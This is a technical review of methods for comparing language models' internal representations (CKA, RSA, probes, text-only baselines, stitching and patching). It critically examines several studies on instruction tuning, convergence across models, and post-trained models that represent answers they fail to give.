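Documents about one false claim train a model on a single topic, while instruction tuning covers many kinds of request, each paired with a good answer. Nobody can write a matching dataset that reverses everything instruction tuning teaches. To find out what an instruction-tuned model has learned, researchers have compared its layers with those of other models and treated close similarity as a sign of shared knowledge.

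Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, make this inference explicit. Their method, MOSSA (model-oriented sub-population and spectral analysis), compares a control model trained on a single task, such as translation, with an experimental model, which is either trained on that task and many others or is the base model. If the experimental model arranges its vectors for translation requests much as the control model does, they infer that it stores what the control model learned about translation. They use CKA for every task, so they can compare translation and sentiment analysis on the same scale, which is hard to do with probes.

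### Task knowledge in the middle layers

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers, on Flan 2021, a collection of more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. Each dataset has ten templates that word its instruction differently. They trained one model on the whole mixture except seven held-out tasks, and more than 60 control models on one task each. All the training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. At each layer, they computed linear CKA from the vectors for the last token of the instruction.

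The base model closely matched the control models in the early layers. In later layers, its similarity to them generally fell, and it varied widely between tasks. It was high for sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and answering questions from memory, and low for translation, summarisation and coreference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pretraining already encodes the first group of tasks well but not the second.

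The instruction-tuned model showed a different pattern, which they divide into three groups of layers.

| Layers | Similarity to the single-task models | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Lower than the base model's for many tasks | Shared |
| 10–15 | High for all tasks | Transition |
| 16–32 | Still high, but a little less so | Refinement |

Two other analyses also point to a change in the middle layers. From those layers on, the tuned model's vectors formed more distinct groups by task than the base model's did, and accounting for 99% of their variance required more principal components.

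It is less clear that the similarity measures stored knowledge. All the models began with the same weights, so the CKA between the base model and a control model depends on how much training changed the control model's vectors. If training on sentiment analysis hardly changes them, the two models stay similar regardless of how much the base model knows about sentiment. Zhao and colleagues themselves take high similarity in the early layers to mean that little changed, but in the later layers they take it to mean that the base model encodes the task.

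Answer format could also explain the high CKA. At the last token of the instruction, the model is about to produce the first word of its answer. Two models trained to translate both predict the start of a sentence in the target language, while a base model might just as well continue the instruction. Ray Choudhury and colleagues trained models on random answers, which suggests a control. A model trained on sentiment questions with randomly assigned answers would learn to reply "positive" or "negative", but not when to use each. If the instruction-tuned model resembled this control just as closely, the high CKA would reflect the format.

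Zhao and colleagues' results show that the tuned model's CKA varies with the surface of the text. Across inputs, it correlated with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which depends only on sentence and word length. The correlation rose from 0.11 at layer 10 to 0.38 at layer 15. They use the grade level as a stand-in for specialised vocabulary and conclude that the tuned model encodes more information about tasks that have such vocabulary. That is possible, but long sentences could also affect CKA directly.

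The seven tasks left out of the tuned model's training had no identifiable transition layers. In the later layers, the tuned model was still more similar to the control models than the base model was. Because the tuned model hadn't trained on data from these tasks, some of the similarity must come from something the tasks have in common. This could be skills that carry over from related tasks or a general tendency to respond to instructions.

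### Subjects in early layers, answer letters in late ones

Researchers can check directly what the vectors group together when the inputs are labelled. Doimo, Serra and colleagues did this in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), using 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. They compared a pretrained model that received only the question, the same model with up to five solved examples in the prompt, and a version fine-tuned on MMLU questions until it was about as accurate as the model with five examples.

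At each layer, they clustered the vectors for the prompt's last token. They then used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to compare the clusters with the questions' subjects and with the answer letters A to D. An ARI of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

| Model | Subject, five examples | Letter, five examples | Letter, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | under 0.05 | 0.25 |
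| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | under 0.05 | 0.20 |

The match with subjects peaked in the first few layers, and without examples it stayed below 0.27. The match with letters appeared in the second half of the network, where fine-tuning also changed the vectors most. At layer 13 of the two smaller models, a question kept about 50% of its nearest neighbours after fine-tuning; at layer 17, it kept about 30%. This roughly agrees with the change that Zhao and colleagues found in the middle layers.

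Doimo and colleagues conclude that the examples help a model identify the subject earlier and more accurately. A simpler explanation is that prompts on the same subject share text. The examples came from a part of MMLU that has only five per subject, so all the chemistry questions probably came with the same five examples in a different order. Vectors that include information from the prompt would then cluster by subject even if the model had no concept of chemistry.

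The letters, on the other hand, are an answer format. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and lists Canberra second. In a late layer of the fine-tuned model, the question's vector should be near those of law and chemistry questions whose answer is also B. If Canberra is listed fourth instead, the vector should be near the D group, even though the fact and the model's knowledge of it are the same.

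A model needs knowledge to choose the right letter, so the clusters' match with the correct letters reflects some knowledge. But a calculation suggests that the clusters contain little beyond the choice of letter. If a model's vectors were clustered purely by the letter it was going to choose, and it got 65% of the questions right with its errors spread evenly, the ARI would be 0.28. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B had that accuracy and an ARI of 0.25. For the other two models, with accuracies of 78.5% and 62%, the calculation gives 0.51 and 0.24, compared with the observed 0.45 and 0.20. If two such models have similar late layers, we may learn little more from this than that they often choose the same letters, which we could see from their answers.

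The 70-billion-parameter model also grouped questions by letter without fine-tuning, when the prompt included examples.

### Sixteen models and 800 problems

Models from different developers start from different weights and are not trained on exactly the same data, so similarity between them is more surprising. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a common representation of reality as they improve. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that such convergence is weak evidence of how the models reason.

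The study tested 16 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems. It took 200 problems each from benchmarks of school mathematics (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and everyday situations (HellaSwag). The main results are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models and use vectors from the last token of the prompt.

| What they compared | CKA |
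|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Untrained models with random weights | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

Usama and Chang take the higher similarity on hard problems as evidence against the hypothesis, which would predict the most agreement where models represent the world correctly. But the effect varies between benchmarks. Similarity was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for everyday situations, and it was lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average about 0.02, less than a third of the 0.067 in the pooled data. The pooled hard and easy groups may contain different proportions of each benchmark, which could produce much of the difference between them.

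They suggest that mathematics is an exception because few methods lead to a correct answer, so successful models have to work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. It seems clear that instruction tuning isn't the cause of the pooled gap, since four base models showed a larger one (0.962 for problems that none of them solved, 0.827 for problems that all of them solved).

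The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 depends on where the "decision" is placed. Usama and Chang place it at the first layer where a probe predicts better than chance whether the model's answer will be correct. If a model does better on some benchmarks than others, the probe could do this by detecting which benchmark a question comes from, long before the model has reached an answer. In a separate analysis, they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers but don't explain how this fits with 0.274.

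They then trained such a probe on one model and applied it to another to test whether the models share information about correctness. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome. The advantage is small, and recognising the benchmark could again account for it. Usama and Chang also don't explain how a probe fitted to one model's vectors can be applied to a model with a different number of units.

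The paper claims that the models share this information but hardly use it. Removing the corresponding directions from the activations changed only 1.5% of answers. However, this figure comes from the five problems that all 14 models had solved, which gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one changed answer. On the larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed.

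Even a precise estimate would not settle the question, because the probe predicts whether an answer will be correct, not what the answer is. A model might represent how familiar a problem looks, which could predict its success without helping it choose between the options. Removing that signal would leave most answers unchanged, even if the models also shared the knowledge they used to answer.

### Unrelated vectors with a CKA of 0.95

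The CKA values are also hard to interpret because ordinary CKA can be high for unrelated vectors. This can happen even if two models give each input a vector of independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because the tables of dot products that linear CKA compares include each input's dot product with itself.

A vector's dot product with itself is then about p. With any other vector, it is 0 on average and typically about √p in size. When we multiply the two tables entry by entry, the n diagonal entries contribute p² each, and the products of the other entries roughly cancel out. The squared entries of a single table add up to np² on the diagonal and about n²p elsewhere. So

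CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = 1 / (1 + n/p)

With 200 inputs and 4,096 units, this is 0.95, so two lists of random numbers would look more alike than the models do in any row of the table above.

Real activations are less extreme because a few directions usually account for much of their variance. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, one can replace p in the formula with an effective number of dimensions:

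d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The next table gives the CKA that the formula predicts for two unrelated models.

| Effective dimensions | 5 inputs | 200 inputs | 800 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The groups of hard and easy problems are similar in size (201 and 224), so this inflation doesn't explain the gap between them. It could explain why the CKA went back up to 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved, since five inputs can give such a score even when the representations are not similar. Usama and Chang also found a higher CKA on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906), and concluded that agreement on answers does not drive similarity. Inflation may also affect this comparison, because the number of problems in each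 set varied from pair to pair and smaller sets tend to score higher.

The comparison of trained and untrained models is more vulnerable to this inflation. Usama and Chang conclude from it that training makes models less similar. But if training concentrates the variance in fewer directions, it reduces the inflation, so CKA could fall even while the real similarity grows. The overlap between each problem's five nearest neighbours is better evidence for their conclusion. It was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, while chance would give less than 0.01 with 800 problems. Even untrained models therefore tend to place the same problems close together, perhaps because random weights still give similar vectors to texts that share words.

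For another baseline, they found a CKA of exactly 0.000 at the embedding layer, before any processing, and attributed this to the models' different vocabularies. Because of the inflation, however, even unrelated vectors should score above zero. A more likely reason is that every prompt ended with the same token, which has the same embedding in all 800 problems, so subtracting the mean leaves only zeros.

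Debiased versions of CKA correct for the inflation caused by the diagonal entries. Usama and Chang cite Murphy and colleagues (2024) on this correction but use ordinary CKA, relying instead on centring the activations and on the neighbour overlap. Centring is already part of CKA and does not remove the inflation. Standard RSA avoids this problem because it leaves out the diagonal. Researchers can also estimate the inflation by shuffling the order of the inputs for one model and recomputing the score.

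Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, describe a study in which Gröger and colleagues adjusted similarity scores for model width and the choice of layers. After the adjustment, the tendency of larger models to be more alike mostly disappeared for global measures but remained for measures based on nearest neighbours.

### Scores that depend on the inputs

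A debiased score can still be high merely because some inputs resemble each other on the surface. Usama and Chang's 800 problems come from four benchmarks that look quite different from one another, so any two models that represent mathematics problems differently from half-finished stories will score as similar to some extent.

Suppose two models share nothing except the ability to recognise the benchmark. Telling four equally large groups apart takes three directions, and suppose these account for 30% of the variance in each model. The other 70% is spread evenly over 100 directions that are unrelated between the models. With so many inputs that the inflation is negligible, linear CKA is

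(0.3²/3) / (0.3²/3 + 0.7²/100) ≈ 0.86

Most of the variance is not shared, but the score is about as high as many scores that researchers report as strong convergence. Zhao and colleagues' ten templates could have a similar effect, because two models that encode the template will represent the same requests as similar.

Deconfounding, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2022, aims to remove this effect. Let K be the table of similarities inside a model and K₀ the table of similarities between the raw inputs. A regression estimates how much of K the input similarities can predict, and one subtracts that part:

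K̃ = K − aK₀

The researcher then compares what is left of the two models' tables. In the earlier four-sentence example, a model that tracked only topic had a correlation of 0.45 with the meaning column. If K₀ is the topic column, nothing remains of that model's table, so the misleading correlation disappears.

For real text, K₀ is hard to choose. Word overlap is easy to compute, but it misses some similarities in topic and format. Controlling for it can also remove too much, because sentences that make similar claims often share words. Usama and Chang mention deconfounding but don't apply it, so their study doesn't show how much of the similarity would remain afterward.

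Inputs can also make two models look less alike than they are. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with a network of four units that represents directions on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to a different direction, and these four directions are 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four by any angle φ does not change what the network encodes, because a linear readout can still recover the input perfectly.

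However, the similarities between inputs change. For two inputs at right angles, the dot product is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when the units point straight at the inputs and 0.5 when they point halfway between them. The linear CKA between the two versions is therefore 0.82, although they contain the same information. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth find the same effect in networks trained on images. They do not study language models, but their result is a reason not to treat a low CKA score as proof that two models know or compute different things.

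### When similarity does track function

There is also evidence that similarity scores measure something useful. Almudévar and Ortega, whose theorem covers only perfect equivalence, also tested imperfect similarity in 58 vision models. They measured how well a simple map ψ can reconstruct one model's vectors Z₂ from another's, Z₁:

S = 1 − (mean squared error of ψ(Z₁)) / (variance of Z₂)

The score was the lower of the values computed in the two directions. It correlated strongly with CKA (R² = 0.937) and RSA (R² = 0.912), so a high CKA usually meant that one set of vectors could approximate the other after a rotation and rescaling.

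They also tested whether one model's vectors work inside another by passing them through a trained connecting layer into the other model's later layers. When S was close to 1, the combined model almost always kept over 95% of the second model's original accuracy. Many pairs with a low S also kept that much accuracy, which their theory allows.

One of their experiments tested the same image models on 100 narrow classes and on 20 broader classes that group the narrow ones. Two models that were interchangeable for the narrow classes were almost always interchangeable for the broad ones, but the reverse was not necessarily true. If a topic is like a broad class and a particular fact is like a narrow one, agreement on topic does not imply agreement on facts. These experiments did not include transformers, and the comparison with CKA used only one simple type of network, so the link may be weaker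 in language models.

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction, from what models output to how they represent the input. Given a context x, a language model gives each token y a score, or logit, equal to the dot product of the last layer's vector f(x) and an output vector g(y), then turns these scores into probabilities. Earlier work had shown that if two models assign identical probabilities to all tokens in all contexts, their last-layer vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided the vectors use every dimension.

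Real models are never identical, so Nielsen and colleagues ask what follows when two models' outputs are only close. The answer depends on how closeness is measured. Language models are usually trained on a loss related to KL divergence, which barely changes when the probabilities of very unlikely tokens change. The KL divergence between two models can therefore be close to zero even when no linear map brings their vectors close together. Nielsen and colleagues instead use the logit distance d, the root mean square of the differences between logits, and prove that a small d guarantees a high average canonical correlation between the models' last layers.

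KL divergence gives a guarantee only if every token's probability stays above some minimum τ:

d² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) · KL

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/32,000, and the factor in front of KL is then about 14 million. Even a tiny KL divergence of 0.001 only guarantees that d² is below 14,000. Nielsen and colleagues saw this effect in practice when they trained image models to imitate a teacher. Students trained with KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions without keeping its concepts linearly recoverable. Training on logit distance preserved these concepts much better.

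The theorem gives some support to the idea that similar representations go with similar behaviour. If two last layers are far from linearly related, the models' logits must differ. However, the theorem applies only to models with the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions in the last layer, which excludes most of the pairs Usama and Chang compared. The theorem is also about canonical correlation, which ignores any stretching of the space, so it does not guarantee a high CKA.

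Shared training explains similarity more directly. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied how much two models' training data and tasks overlapped. To separate the two factors, they made 800,000 images, each showing a coloured shape and a digit. Two models could then train on the same images, with one naming the shape and the other the digit, or with both naming everything. Similarity rose with overlap in either data or tasks, and the effect was strongest when both increased together.

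Li and colleagues found the same trend in small language models. But each "task" in their study was a particular collection of text, such as Shakespeare or computer code, so topic and style varied along with the task. Their result is consistent with the similarity between Zhao and colleagues' multi-task and single-task models, which had trained on some of the same data and tasks, but it doesn't show whether those models shared facts, vocabulary or answer format. Following the image experiment, researchers could test this by training two models on the same passages with different questions, which would keep the topic fixed while changing the required knowledge.

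### What the agreement consists of

Wu and Khosla's study, from October 2026, is the most direct attempt to find out what language models' representations have in common. They used RSA on the second-to-last layer of 16 models, including relatives of BERT, versions of GPT-2 and more recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. On ordinary web text, the average correlation between models was about 0.53. When they counted only pairs of texts that were very close together in at least one of the two models, it dropped to about 0.10. The models' representations broadly match in which texts are far apart, but match much less in how they distinguish similar texts.

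That would be expected if topic accounted for most of the agreement, but topic does not explain all of it. Wu and Khosla also compared the models on groups of 50 sentences that had something in common. The correlation was 0.48 across a varied set of 150 sentences, 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning but different wording and grammar, and 0.33 among sentences with the same grammar but different content.

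The second figure is the most informative about knowledge. When all 50 sentences assert the same thing, agreement between the models can't come from differences in what the sentences assert. Apart from slight shifts in meaning between paraphrases, it can only come from wording and grammar, yet it was as high as for the varied sentences. Even lists of invented words, which have neither meaning nor sentence structure, gave a correlation of 0.31.

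Wu and Khosla also developed a test that changes the input for only one of the two models. They correlate the first model's distances between the original sentences with the second model's distances between original and altered sentences. If the alteration affects something the models agree about, the correlation should fall. Paraphrasing lowered it only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. The agreement therefore depends on more than which words a sentence contains.

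Changes in logical scope, such as replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Wu and Khosla suggest that the models share a representation of what such sentences logically imply. But this change also removes the word "nobody", the same clue that revealed contradictions in SNLI. They counter that the effect grows through the middle layers, whereas one might expect a single word to have its effect from the start. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because later layers could also amplify the word's effect.

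Role swaps don't have this problem, since they keep all the words. Replacing "The president advised the doctor" with "The doctor advised the president" hardly changed the correlation, and two alternative measures gave the same result. Two of these models could therefore score as highly similar even if one reversed who advised whom.

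## Post-trained models that represent an answer and do not give it

In Delbari and Pilehvar's numerical test, a flat boundary separated the classes in BERT's vectors even though the model often chose the wrong label. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked for the same gap in newer models and measured how post-training changes it. He compared six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. For three of them, the developers also released checkpoints saved between post-training stages. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

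The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock used 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each human text had AI-written counterparts on the same topic. Laubrock never tested a probe on a human text or its counterparts if the probe had trained on any of them, so recognising a topic could not help the probe.

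### Sensitivity and bias

Accuracy is a poor measure for this task, because a model may answer "human" almost every time. Signal detection theory separates such a bias from the ability to tell the two classes apart, which it measures with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, here the share of AI texts that a model labels as AI. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of human texts that it labels as AI. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

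Suppose a model answers "AI" for 69% of the AI texts and 31% of the human texts. The z values are 0.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1. Another model answers "AI" for 84% of the AI texts and 50% of the human texts. It answers "AI" more often, but its d′ is also 1. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, and a negative d′ means that the model answers "AI" more often for human texts than for AI texts.

Laubrock calculated d′ from each model's preference between the two answers, the log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). The AUC of these preferences is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, and

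d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The two formulas agree if the scores in both classes follow normal curves with the same spread. A d′ of 1 then corresponds to an AUC of 0.76.

### Authorship judgments

The table compares the probes and a word-frequency classifier with the models' own answers. In the lower rows, the first number is for the base model and the second is for the final post-trained model. Both models were given the same plain prompt.

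| Judge | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Word frequencies | 1.73 | near maximum | near maximum |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
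| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

The probes separated the classes well in every model, but most answers were near chance or below it. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size from chance lowers the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.41. Across three prompt wordings, the average drop was 0.29, but d′ fell with all three in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, most of the change on the textbook summaries came with SFT, and later stages added little.

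A user might not notice this, because in 23 of the 36 conditions in the table the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The negative values therefore describe how the models' preferences rank the texts, not a large increase in wrong answers after post-training. A general bias toward answering "human" cannot explain these values, because it would shift all texts equally and leave their order unchanged.

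The models seem to fail partly because they associate the wrong features with AI. In the chats, most post-trained models favoured "AI" for texts with long words, many nouns and low readability, although the AI messages in this collection were less formal than the students'. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt usually raised d′, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

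### Text-only baselines

The second row of the table weakens the claim that the models represent authorship. Word frequencies alone identified AI texts at least as well as the probes did. On the chats, a probe reached 1.48 using only the average of the input embeddings, which are the vectors a model looks up for each token before any processing. A vector that encodes a text's words contains the information a word-frequency classifier needs, and the probe learns from labels which words to count.

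The probes also did not find a single signal for AI authorship. When Laubrock trained them on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chats, they tended to rate human writing as more AI-like than AI writing, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models. A signal that reverses with the kind of text fails the first test for knowledge, that it should survive a change of wording. Laubrock acknowledges that what the models failed to use was a set of ordinary cues, not a deep representation of authorship.

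A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labelled examples as the probe, but using only their text. It measures how well the wording predicts the real labels, whereas selectivity uses arbitrary labels to measure how well a probe can memorise. If the baseline scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has computed anything beyond the words.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used this baseline for probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The text-only classifiers counted single words, word pairs or short sequences of characters, and the one that counted character sequences did best. Tsatsos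 then tested the same probes on prompts from OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Judge | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

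On XSTest, the probes clearly outperformed the text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, their lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. They also flagged roughly a third of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were partly detecting alarming topics.

Even the probes' lead on XSTest may overstate how much they detect of what a prompt asks for. A word-count classifier trained on only 450 prompts learns nothing about words that don't appear in them, whereas a model's vectors already place "murder" near "kill". A probe can therefore recognise more alarming words without using what the sentence asks for. Laubrock's average of the input embeddings would be a stricter baseline, because it has the same advantage with synonyms but contains no information about how the words combine.

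### Probes applied to a model's successors

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe from a base model still works on models derived from it. Each base model had two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples produced with its larger R1 model. The probe's AUC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the instruction-tuned ones.

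The vectors themselves had moved a good deal. Tsatsos defined a "safety direction" as the average vector for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones. Distillation rotated it by 31 to 35 degrees and instruction tuning by 17 to 34 degrees. If the classes formed two equal round clouds and the transferred probe lost accuracy only because of a rotation by the angle θ, then

d′(transferred) = d′(successor's own probe) · cos θ

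In the smallest distilled model, θ was 34.9 degrees, so the probe should have kept 82% of the separation, but it kept 98%. In the other three distilled models it kept 88 to 95%, also more than predicted. A probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, so part of the rotation may have been in directions it ignores.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts, so a large rotation is not evidence that training specifically changed the representation of harm.

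The successful transfer shows that the successors kept what the probes use, but that may not be a representation of harmfulness. A text-only classifier would transfer with no loss, since it never receives activations. The Llama probe led the text-only classifier by just 0.03 on OR-Bench, so its transfer is little evidence of anything beyond vocabulary and topic. The same objection applies to Usama and Chang's transferred probe for correctness.

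### Negated statements

Laubrock's second task is better evidence that a model can represent an answer it doesn't give. The models judged 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with one true statement and one false statement in each pair. A word count cannot show where an unfamiliar city is, although the choice of countries might offer some clues. The highest d′ Laubrock could measure with this many pairs was 4.54.

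| Model | Probe, base | Probe, final | Answers, base | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

In four of the base models, the probe scored at its maximum but the models' answers scored much lower, and post-training nearly or fully closed the gap. The other two base models already answered almost perfectly, and post-training made OLMo 3's answers slightly worse. The Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on "True" and "False", so their scores are less reliable.

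Laubrock trained a further probe on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and tested it on negated ones. In the base models, it tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. This suggests that the direction that appeared to encode truth mostly encoded whether the city and the country belong together, which makes an affirmative statement true but a negated one false. After SFT, a probe trained in the same way tended to rank true negated statements higher, with a d′ of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus.

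A truth probe tested only on affirmative statements can succeed by detecting a familiar association. This concern applies to truth probes in general, including those that Slocum and colleagues used for implanted facts.

Post-training hardly changed the answers to affirmative statements about diverse facts. In OLMo 2, d′ rose from 1.79 to 1.84, while a probe on the base model reached 2.15. The base model's answers already used most of the information the probe could find, so using it better could not have raised the score much. Post-training therefore helped where the answers scored well below the probe, but it did little for these statements, where the model seems to have lacked the facts.

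### Exchanging parts of two models

Laubrock used model stitching between the base and SFT models to find out where post-training changes a judgment. The lower layers of one model pass their vectors to the upper layers of the other. This works without an adapter because both models started from the same weights.

On the textbook summaries, the lower layers determined the result, so post-training affected more than the final step of producing an answer. Apertus has 32 layers, and its d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after SFT. With the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, d′ was 0.59, and with the first 8 from the SFT model and the rest from the base model, it was −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the full decline. For the negated statements, the important layers were higher, at about 9 to 16 in both models.

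The stitched models sometimes scored higher or lower than both of the models they were made from. One with only its first layer from the Apertus SFT model reached 0.73. When scores are near chance, a small disturbance can reorder many texts, so these results only roughly locate the weights responsible for the change.

Activation patching is more selective. Laubrock ran one model on a prompt, saved its vectors after a certain layer, and inserted some of them into the other model at the same layer. This method can exchange only the vectors for the text, or only those for the question and answer cue that follow it. The table shows d′ for Apertus on the textbook summaries, with the exchange at layer 16.

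| Model that answers | No exchange | Other model's vectors for the text | Other model's vectors after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| SFT | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

The vectors for the tokens after the text transferred the whole difference, while those for the text itself transferred almost none. The pattern was the same in OLMo 2. These results fit the idea that post-training changes how the model uses its representation of a text without changing the representation itself.

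However, a null result for the text's own vectors depends partly on the layer at which they are exchanged. By layer 16, the later positions have already taken in information from the text. After the last layer, exchanging the text's vectors could not affect the answer in any model, because the answer comes from the final position. The lower layers are more informative. In Apertus, the text's vectors transferred 22 to 64% of the difference at most of these layers, while in OLMo 2 they transferred none.

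For the negated statements, by contrast, inserting the SFT model's vectors for just the statement into the OLMo 2 base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement, although the base model did all the later processing. In the other three models that Laubrock traced, the highest share was between 19 and 45%. The result for OLMo 2 also held when the statement came first, so that the model processed it before the question appeared. SFT had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation.

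Linear CKA would have been a poor guide to these changes. On the textbook summaries, it scored the text's vectors between 0.97 and 0.999 in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, which makes them look nearly identical. But ordinary CKA is inflated with so few texts, so Laubrock gives more weight to the contrast between these scores and those at the answer position, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

### Two thousand labelled judgments

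Post-training made authorship judgments worse and judgments about negation better, perhaps because of the training data. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used for OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning and found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of these conversations and, in four of the five conditions, added 1,994 judgments of German news texts. These four conditions differed in the labels or the question. One labelled the more formal texts as AI regardless of who wrote them, and another asked about the newspaper section instead of the author. The table shows the average d′ over three runs.

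| Added judgments | New texts from the same source | Newspaper segments | Textbooks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formal texts labelled AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Newspaper section | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on the chats. Probes at the text positions transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. Laubrock concludes that the base model already had the information and that a little training made it use the information in its answers.

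Probes are also trained on labelled examples, so a version of the text-only objection applies to the fine-tuned model too. The model could simply have learned which words are common in AI-written news. Word-frequency classifiers trained on the same kind of news also ranked the chats in the wrong order.

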